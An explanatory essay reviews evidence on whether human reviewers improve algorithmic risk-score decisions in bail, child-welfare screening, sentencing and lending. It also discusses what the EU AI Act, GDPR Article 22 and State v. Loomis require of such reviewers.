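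According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulations showed that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no change in crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court. A court could not get both reductions in full.

The judges had the most trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk, and the stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. The judges also gave the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and jailing low-risk people who faced a serious one.

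A second model, which the researchers trained to copy the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges. Because the model applied the judges' habits the same way every time, its advantage suggests that the judges' departures from those habits were mostly noise.

Rambachan reanalysed the same records in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Letting the algorithm make only the decisions where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether it should make every decision depended on how a court weighs liberty against misconduct.

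### Comparing judge and score at the same release rate

The New York study measures how much judges' decisions could improve, but not how judges use the risk scores they are shown. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges have received risk scores since the mid-2000s. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain.

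The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. Some of these overrides may have nothing to do with skill, because a judge can rank people by risk in the same order as the algorithm and still want to release more of them than it recommends.

To set such preferences aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 (15%) miss court or are arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. If 10 of those (12.5%) would have committed misconduct, the judge's misconduct rate is 2.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. The difference would be zero if the judge ranked defendants as the algorithm does, because both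 would release the same 80 people.

The judge has jailed some of those 80 low-scoring people, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers use other judges' cases to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people who were jailed. Whoever is on duty takes the cases that come in, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. Suppose that judges who released 90% of the low-scoring defendants saw misconduct among 12% of those released, and judges who released 95% saw it among 12.5%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 13%.

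Without this step, the records would show only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The Dane County trial also gave only a range.

### Most judges did worse

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The table compares their record with two alternatives. Its last figure is the judges' rate minus 2.4 points.

| Who chooses the people to release | Misconduct among those released |
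| --- | --- |
| The judges | 15.9% |
| A lottery | 14.7% |
| The algorithm, at the judges' release rates | about 13.5% |

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a lottery would have. The 90% and 10% figures are still in the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version (2025), while the 2.4-point figure comes from the working papers.

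The researchers add that the city could lower the misconduct rate among released defendants by releasing everyone. The total number of misconduct cases would still rise. The judges release about 83 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of those 83 commit misconduct. Releasing all 100 would lead to nearly 15 cases.

Some of these shares are much more certain than others. The margin of error around the 90% runs from a little under 80% to all of the judges, so the finding that most did worse is solid. But the 10% who did better could be a fifth of the judges or almost none, and the share who did worse than a lottery could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

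Individual judges are even harder to rate, because an average judge in the data released about 500 people, and chance alone would often move a misconduct rate of 16% by a percentage point or two. But when Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who looked one point worse than another in the first half was on average 0.69 points worse in the second. That is good evidence that judges differ in skill, but it does not prove that any of them beats the algorithm.

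Money bail makes the 2.4-point gap between judges and the algorithm harder to interpret. The researchers count defendants as released if they pay bail and as detained if they cannot. If a judge sets $5,000 bail for two defendants and only one can pay, the same decision is counted as one release and one detention. Part of the gap may therefore come from sorting defendants by wealth, which the algorithm's ranking does not do.

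The city's tool is a simple points system. When the researchers replaced it in their analysis with a better algorithm, a machine learning model built like the one in the New York study, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose slightly, to 95%.

### What the better judges did

Angelova and colleagues used a generous standard to identify the better judges. They counted a judge as high-skill unless, based on the records, it was at least 90% likely that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so a judge who was 80% likely to have done worse still counted.

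The high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill judges had rates 3.5 points above it. For the overall average to be 2.4 points above the algorithm's rate, the high-skill group must have handled about a fifth of the cases, so it is probably larger than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. Luck has probably also exaggerated the gap between the two groups, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same outcomes they then compared.

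The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same levels of risk and for defendants with similar records, but they differed in how they used private information. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using the facts already in the score, and the two models performed almost identically. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

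Some of that private information appears in the report, which gives the defendant's address, phone number and full charges, and any warning from the court's pretrial officer. Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact helps much in predicting misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or people the officer had warned about, although both facts do predict misconduct. These differences explain little of the shortfall. Adding the extra facts to the model raised the part of the 3.5 points that it could explain from 0.7 to 1.0, an increase well within the margin of error. The rest is inconsistency or depends on something the report does not record.

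The groups also set different conditions. For defendants with the same score, high-skill judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges were 9.9 points more likely to set money bail. High-skill judges may therefore have beaten the algorithm partly because supervision or treatment kept some of the people they released out of trouble, and not only because they predicted better.

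One test shows directly that noise affects judges' decisions. Judges occasionally hear the case of someone arrested for a killing, a rape or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case gives them almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate did not change. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, and the drop was mostly among people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Misconduct among those released barely changed, so the extra detention did little to improve safety.

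Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. That fits the court data, but the sample is small.

Courts cannot easily pick out good judges in advance. Years of experience, a law degree, political party and time as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the researchers tested eight traits, and chance would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

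About a third of the judges were fairer than the algorithm, meaning they had a smaller gap between their release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. The more accurate judges tended to be in this group.

### A hotline tool that showed wrong scores

The better judges show that some reviewers improve on the algorithm, but not whether reviewers can tell when a particular score is wrong. An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see whether they can. In August 2016 the county gave its child abuse hotline a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with public services. Call workers decide whether to investigate, but if the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, they need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

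*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a fault that made the tool read some of the records as zero. A family with several earlier reports could appear to have none, and its score would be too low. The county found the fault only later. The researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls up to December 2017, so they could compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

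Workers did not follow the tool blindly. When families had the same displayed score, workers investigated them at different rates depending on whether that score was right. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated 57% of the calls wrongly placed in the group needing a supervisor's approval, compared with 66% of the group as a whole.

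Of the families it investigated in the 11-to-15 band, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and for 15% of the others. At least by the agency's own judgment, the workers were right to be concerned.

This counts against the claim that reviewers cannot detect an algorithm's errors. That claim rests mostly on experiments with lay people who had no information the algorithm lacked. The hotline workers had heard the call and could open the records that the tool had misread. Many had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after the tool is introduced will learn to read the records equally well.

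The fault was especially easy to catch, though, because a worker could do so by noticing that the family had a history, without suspecting the tool. Most errors in risk scores leave no such sign in the records, and the hotline data provide no evidence that workers can spot those. Workers were also better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which they clearly corrected only at the top of the scale.

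De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that officials had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but went along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

The workers did respond to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, but they chose different calls. They investigated 71% of the calls whose corrected scores were high enough to need approval, up from 58%. The share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%.

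De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the tool arrived. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of hotline decisions and interviewed workers. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, while the workers' decisions produced a gap of 9 points. The workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for information the algorithm lacked. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions, because it could come from investigating fewer Black children who were in danger as well as fewer who were not.

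### Kentucky judges and a recommendation

In bail courts, overrides have sometimes widened racial gaps. Kentucky's tool adds up points for a defendant's record. From March 2011, up to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. The June 2011 reform recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that the reform changed much less than its supporters had expected. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits.

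Albright also compared defendants by race in a 2024 version of the paper. Before the reform, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races avoided money bail about equally often. The recommendation raised that share by 17.5 points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

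Most of the gap between white and Black defendants arose from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating the races differently. Suppose that one judge sees 90 white and 10 Black low-risk defendants and drops money bail for 20% of each group. Another sees 50 white and 50 Black low-risk defendants and drops it for 10% of each group. Each judge treats the races alike, but overall about 16% of the white defendants benefit and about 12% of the Black defendants do. In Kentucky, the judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. The disparate interactions in Green and Chen's laboratory were a different problem, because the same people reacted differently to Black and white defendants. Training judges to treat the races alike would do little to close a gap that arises between counties.

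Albright's 2025 version focuses on how much the recommendation influenced judges' decisions, and its abstract doesn't mention the racial comparison. The 2024 estimates were unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from one state and one reform.

### Virginia judges and young offenders

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to steer low-risk people away from prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied when judges departed from the tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status, employment and race predicted departures. Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice implied, and the advice influenced judges less over time.

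The departures for age show why an override may not be a mistake. Like poverty in the sentencing experiment by Skeem and colleagues, youth can make a defendant seem both less blameworthy and more likely to reoffend. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the score suggests may know that the defendant is more likely to reoffend. If so, researchers who count the shorter sentence as a prediction error are assuming an aim the judge did not have.

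Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. Angelova and colleagues largely avoid it by studying bail in a city where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also repeated the comparison for missed court dates alone, for violent arrests alone and for separate groups of defendants, and most judges still did worse than the algorithm. But a judge's aims can differ from the law's. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before a competitive election and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. The judges' view of the defendants probably didn't change for those few weeks, but releasing the wrong person could do more harm to their chances of re-election.

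Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the advice, and found less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so the true rise could be larger.

### Before and after a tool arrives

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw a score in every case, so the 2.4-point difference is between assisted judges and the algorithm alone. The recommendation clearly had some effect on the judges, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 points where it switched from release to detain. But the records cannot show whether it made their decisions more or less accurate, because no judges in the city decided without a score.

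Other researchers compare a court before and after it adopts a tool, so their results may also reflect anything else that changed at the same time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a pooled analysis of 22 studies of this general kind, which found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the analysts rated the evidence as weak. In Kentucky, for example, a 2011 law introduced the recommendation and also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the effect of both changes to the recommendation.

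## What the evidence means for laws that require human review

In many places the law allows courts, lenders and agencies to use a risk score only if a person reviews it. These rules rely on reviewers having certain abilities, and the experiments and court records can partly show whether they have them.

### What three rules ask of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those for credit scoring, public services and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The system's developer (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the bank or agency that uses the system (the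 deployer) to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It and the other high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026), published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that keeps an old scoring system without significant design changes could avoid Article 14 for years.

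Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include cases where the person affected explicitly consents. A lender can also avoid the restriction by having a person decide, but regulators warn in their guidance that this person's involvement must be more than token.

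In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person sign off. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for banks, which make the loan decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, so a loan officer's signature on the refusal makes no difference. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, the court relied on the German judges' description of the facts, in which a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

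In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the change would abandon the general ban. A draft compromise among the member states appears to have dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The European Parliament was still working on the data protection proposals in May 2026 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*).

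In State v. Loomis (2016), the best-known U.S. ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. The court also required each score to come with a list of known concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

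| Rule | What the reviewer must be able to do |
| --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Spot the system's errors, interpret its output and resist automation bias |
| GDPR, Article 22, after the SCHUFA ruling | Reach an independent judgment, with the score as only one consideration |
| State v. Loomis | Discount a flawed score by the right amount, and keep it from deciding the sentence |

In their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, regulators treat constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that no human is really deciding. This test can favor a reviewer who often overrides a good algorithm, and is usually wrong to do so, over one who always follows it.

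### Green's argument against review mandates

Ben Green, who ran the lay experiments on pretrial and loan scores with Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human review do more harm than good. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress the decision-maker's discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. None of the 41 required anyone to test, before a tool came into use, whether people could work with it as intended.

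Green argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. Because lawmakers assume they can, the promise of review reassures people, and agencies adopt tools they should have fixed or dropped. When a tool causes harm, the employee who reviewed its output gets the blame, rather than the officials who bought the tool or the company that built it.

Loomis is Green's main example of false reassurance. He argues that if the court doubted that COMPAS was accurate and fair, it should have kept the scores from judges until the tool improved. He also finds the ruling contradictory, because scores can't improve sentencing if judges aren't allowed to let them change any sentence. This is a strict reading, since the court upheld one sentence because the score had made no difference to it, and did not necessarily bar scores from ever making a difference. Even on a looser reading, judges would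 have to know how much a score had swayed them.

His example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called their investigative work "sloppy". The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

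Green also makes an argument that does not depend on any experiment. Some critics think a tool such as facial recognition or a pretrial risk score would be unjust even if it were accurate. Even effective human review would not resolve that objection, and it might make the tool harder to oppose.

### Which premises survive

The claim that people override algorithms badly rests largely on lay experiments, including Green's own, whose participants had almost no information that the algorithm lacked. Evidence from professionals has since supported it, as about 90% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm. But saying that people "cannot" override well is too strong, because the hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, and a minority of the judges seem to have done better than the tool. In Dane County, researchers found no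 weighting of errors under which the tool clearly did better than the judge.

Green also cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release people, which increases detention, but this pattern varies by court. When the Dane County judge saw the recommendation and departed from it, the judge was more lenient than recommended 162 times and harsher 70 times.

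The evidence for automation bias is weakest for risk scores. Green draws on older research into automated systems and on a study of London police, who judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Professionals given risk scores or similar advice have mostly relied on it too little or shown no bias. The bankers and personnel staff in the Joint Research Centre's experiment largely ignored the advice, and Dutch civil servants deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert.

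This is a problem for Article 14, which names automation bias but no other bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act does not mention algorithm aversion, and that providers may respond by designing systems that encourage too much overriding. The extra errors would then cost the bank money and harm applicants whom officers wrongly refused. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have left out algorithm aversion deliberately because they preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines. Green's argument holds either way, because a reviewer who ignores good advice is also failing at the job.

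Less evidence supports the premise that people cannot weigh a score against other considerations, such as liberty. The support comes from Green and Chen's experiment with laypeople, a similar one with law students, and the experiment in which judges sentenced a fictional drug offender. All three results have other explanations. Albright found that recommendations changed working judges' decisions in Kentucky, but the evidence suggests the judges were trying to avoid blame.

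Accuracy experiments provide little evidence on whether review rules make people accept flawed tools. Green's argument that they do relies mainly on what agencies have written. Allegheny County predicted "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" from its hotline tool because workers would use their discretion. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective but called it merely a second opinion when critics objected. Sele and Chugunova's experiment adds some support, since participants chose the algorithm more often when they could adjust its answers.

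Nobody has measured how many of these tools agencies would have dropped if no reviewer had been available to reassure the public. Keeping a mediocre tool out of court may also leave defendants no better off, because judges make serious errors without a score, as the New York simulations showed.

The point about blame holds even if reviewers do their work well, since they do not choose the tool. It applies better to American practice than to the AI Act, which puts its duties on the provider and the deployer. But the Act divides those duties oddly. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it gives the provider the explicit duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias, although the deployer controls workload, training and time pressure, which also contribute to the bias. They argue that Article 26(2) should oblige deployers to act as well.

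### Proof before use

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a tool in writing and get approval before using it. He does not want to remove reviewers and let algorithms decide.

The agency would first check whether the use is acceptable, since he thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, should be banned. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment, and whether independent tests show the algorithm to be accurate, fair and open to inspection.

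| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people to work with the algorithm would have to show that they can. Developers would test the arrangement on lay people, then on practitioners in a laboratory, and the agency would monitor it in use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Finally, the public or an elected body would decide whether to allow it. Green takes as one model a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public meeting, before using surveillance technology.

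The proposal combines two tests that can give different results. The first is whether people decide better with the tool than without it, and the second is whether they can catch its mistakes. Lay reviewers in Green and Chen's experiments passed the first test but failed the second. An agency that applied only the first test could use those results to justify adopting a tool, while an agency that required the second would have to reject a tool that made its staff more accurate if they couldn't catch its mistakes.

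Laboratory tests may also fail reviewers who would do well on the job. A written exercise would have left out the calls and family records that let Allegheny County's workers catch wrong scores. Tests can also pass reviewers who would do poorly on the job, if volunteers take more care than they would on a busy day.

Field trials avoid this problem but need many cases. The published analysis of the Dane County trial covered 1,891, and chance could move the measured difference in errors by about 7 percentage points. Reducing that margin of error to 2 points would take about twelve times as many cases, or 23,000, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Few counties could supply that many. Results from other places are an imperfect substitute, because judges in Utah and Dane County made very different decisions with the same tool.

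Much therefore depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Green puts the burden of proof on the agency, so in that case the agency doesn't use the tool and people decide alone. A defender of risk scores could fairly reply that unaided judges don't have to pass such a test, and might have failed it in New York. The burden is easier to justify for a new tool that will affect thousands of people at once than for one that would replace a practice already known to be bad. It is also possible to meet, since the child protection trial in which injuries fell by 29% compared workers with and without a score, which is the kind of evidence Green asks for.

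### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Human review can be worth having even if it makes predictions slightly worse. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) draws on a list of nine roles that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price give to people in automated processes. Besides correcting errors, a person may take over when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, answer for it, slow the process down, or protect the dignity of whoever is being judged. Experiments that count wrong predictions don't measure how well reviewers fill these other roles.

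Contestability, the chance to dispute a decision, is the most concrete of these reasons. The defendant who missed court because he was in hospital needs someone who can listen to him and change the outcome. He also needs to know what to dispute. Züger and colleagues report that in a later ruling, C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice required organisations to explain automated decisions so that people can understand which of their data were used and how.

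Dignity is harder to measure, but studies that Green cites found that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. People can object to being reduced to a number even if the assessment is accurate.

These are good reasons, but human review has a downside that the experiments help to estimate. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges' overrides were associated with a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. Someone could reasonably accept that increase so that every defendant gets a hearing before a judge. It would be harder to accept if the judge spent a few seconds on each file and heard nobody.

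Not every reason for human review requires a reviewer before each decision. A rejected borrower could appeal to a person afterwards, which would preserve the chance to object while leaving most decisions to the score. Green warns that this leaves the work of appealing to people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to do it. In bail cases, the defendant might also wait in jail for the appeal, so the case for involving a judge from the start is much stronger.

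Of the reasons for requiring human review, accountability is the most open to abuse. If a bank employee must answer for refusals but cannot realistically change them, the customer can blame someone and still has no remedy. Züger and colleagues conclude that reviewers should not be liable for outcomes they have no means to influence.

### What a working reviewer needs

To learn what those means are, Züger and colleagues studied consumer lending in Germany by holding a discussion with 13 experts and interviewing 19, about half of them from lending institutions. The banks' systems give a traffic-light recommendation. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow marks uncertain cases, which a risk analyst examines and decides largely independently.

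The researchers recommend that other fields also send cases to a person when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. This does not catch mistakes the algorithm makes with high confidence. One adviser described a loan applicant who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. Only someone who understood his situation and had permission to depart from the recommendation could approve the loan.

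Cases like his show why staff need discretion, but the evidence is bank employees' accounts of their own work, and nobody checked whether such customers repaid. The same interviews include less flattering examples. One adviser had heard colleagues turn down a business because another in the same sector had once defaulted. A researcher described a lender that would refuse a consumer loan because an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looked good.

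Reviewers also need to know what the tool does. Züger and colleagues found that staff who used the recommendations every day called the system AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules without machine learning. Some experts greatly overestimated what it could do. Whether a tool counts as AI may also matter legally, because a simple set of rules might fall outside the AI Act's definition, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing in general.

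Pay and workplace culture also shape decisions. An officer whose bonus depends on loan volume has a reason to override refusals, and one judged on forecast accuracy has a reason to be cautious. Staff who fear punishment for a single wrong override may stop overriding. A bank can satisfy the wording of Article 14 by showing an on-screen warning about automation bias, without changing its pay or culture.

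Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But failure would be difficult to prove. One wrong decision cannot show that the reviewer relied too heavily on the system, since a careful person might have made the same mistake. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine working conditions and time stamps showing how long each decision took. They also want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each review arrangement, though they doubt that regulators would require anything so expensive. Requiring such tests would bring European law close to Green's proposal.

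Agencies can improve review without waiting for the law to change. They could tell reviewers to override the score only because of a fact it leaves out, and to write that fact down. This would let reviewers consider the hospital stay and discourage them from counting a criminal record twice. Some agencies already require written reasons or a supervisor's approval for overrides, but Green lists these among the measures that still need evaluation. If the paperwork is a nuisance, staff may follow the tool to avoid it.

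Choosing better reviewers requires records of their past results. In the mid-Atlantic city, the better judges could be identified to some extent from such records, but not from their experience or qualifications. A lender could use these records to decide which officers may override the algorithm. A court would have more trouble doing this, because assigning cases to judges based on their results could threaten judicial independence.

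Audits of overrides face the problem of selective labels, which means that the decision itself determines which outcomes are recorded. A bank has no repayment records for applicants whom its officers refused after the algorithm recommended approval. It could check whether those refusals were sound by lending to a small random share of such applicants. A court could hardly release a random share of the people its judges wanted to jail, so it would have to compare lenient judges with strict ones, as the researchers in the mid-Atlantic city did.
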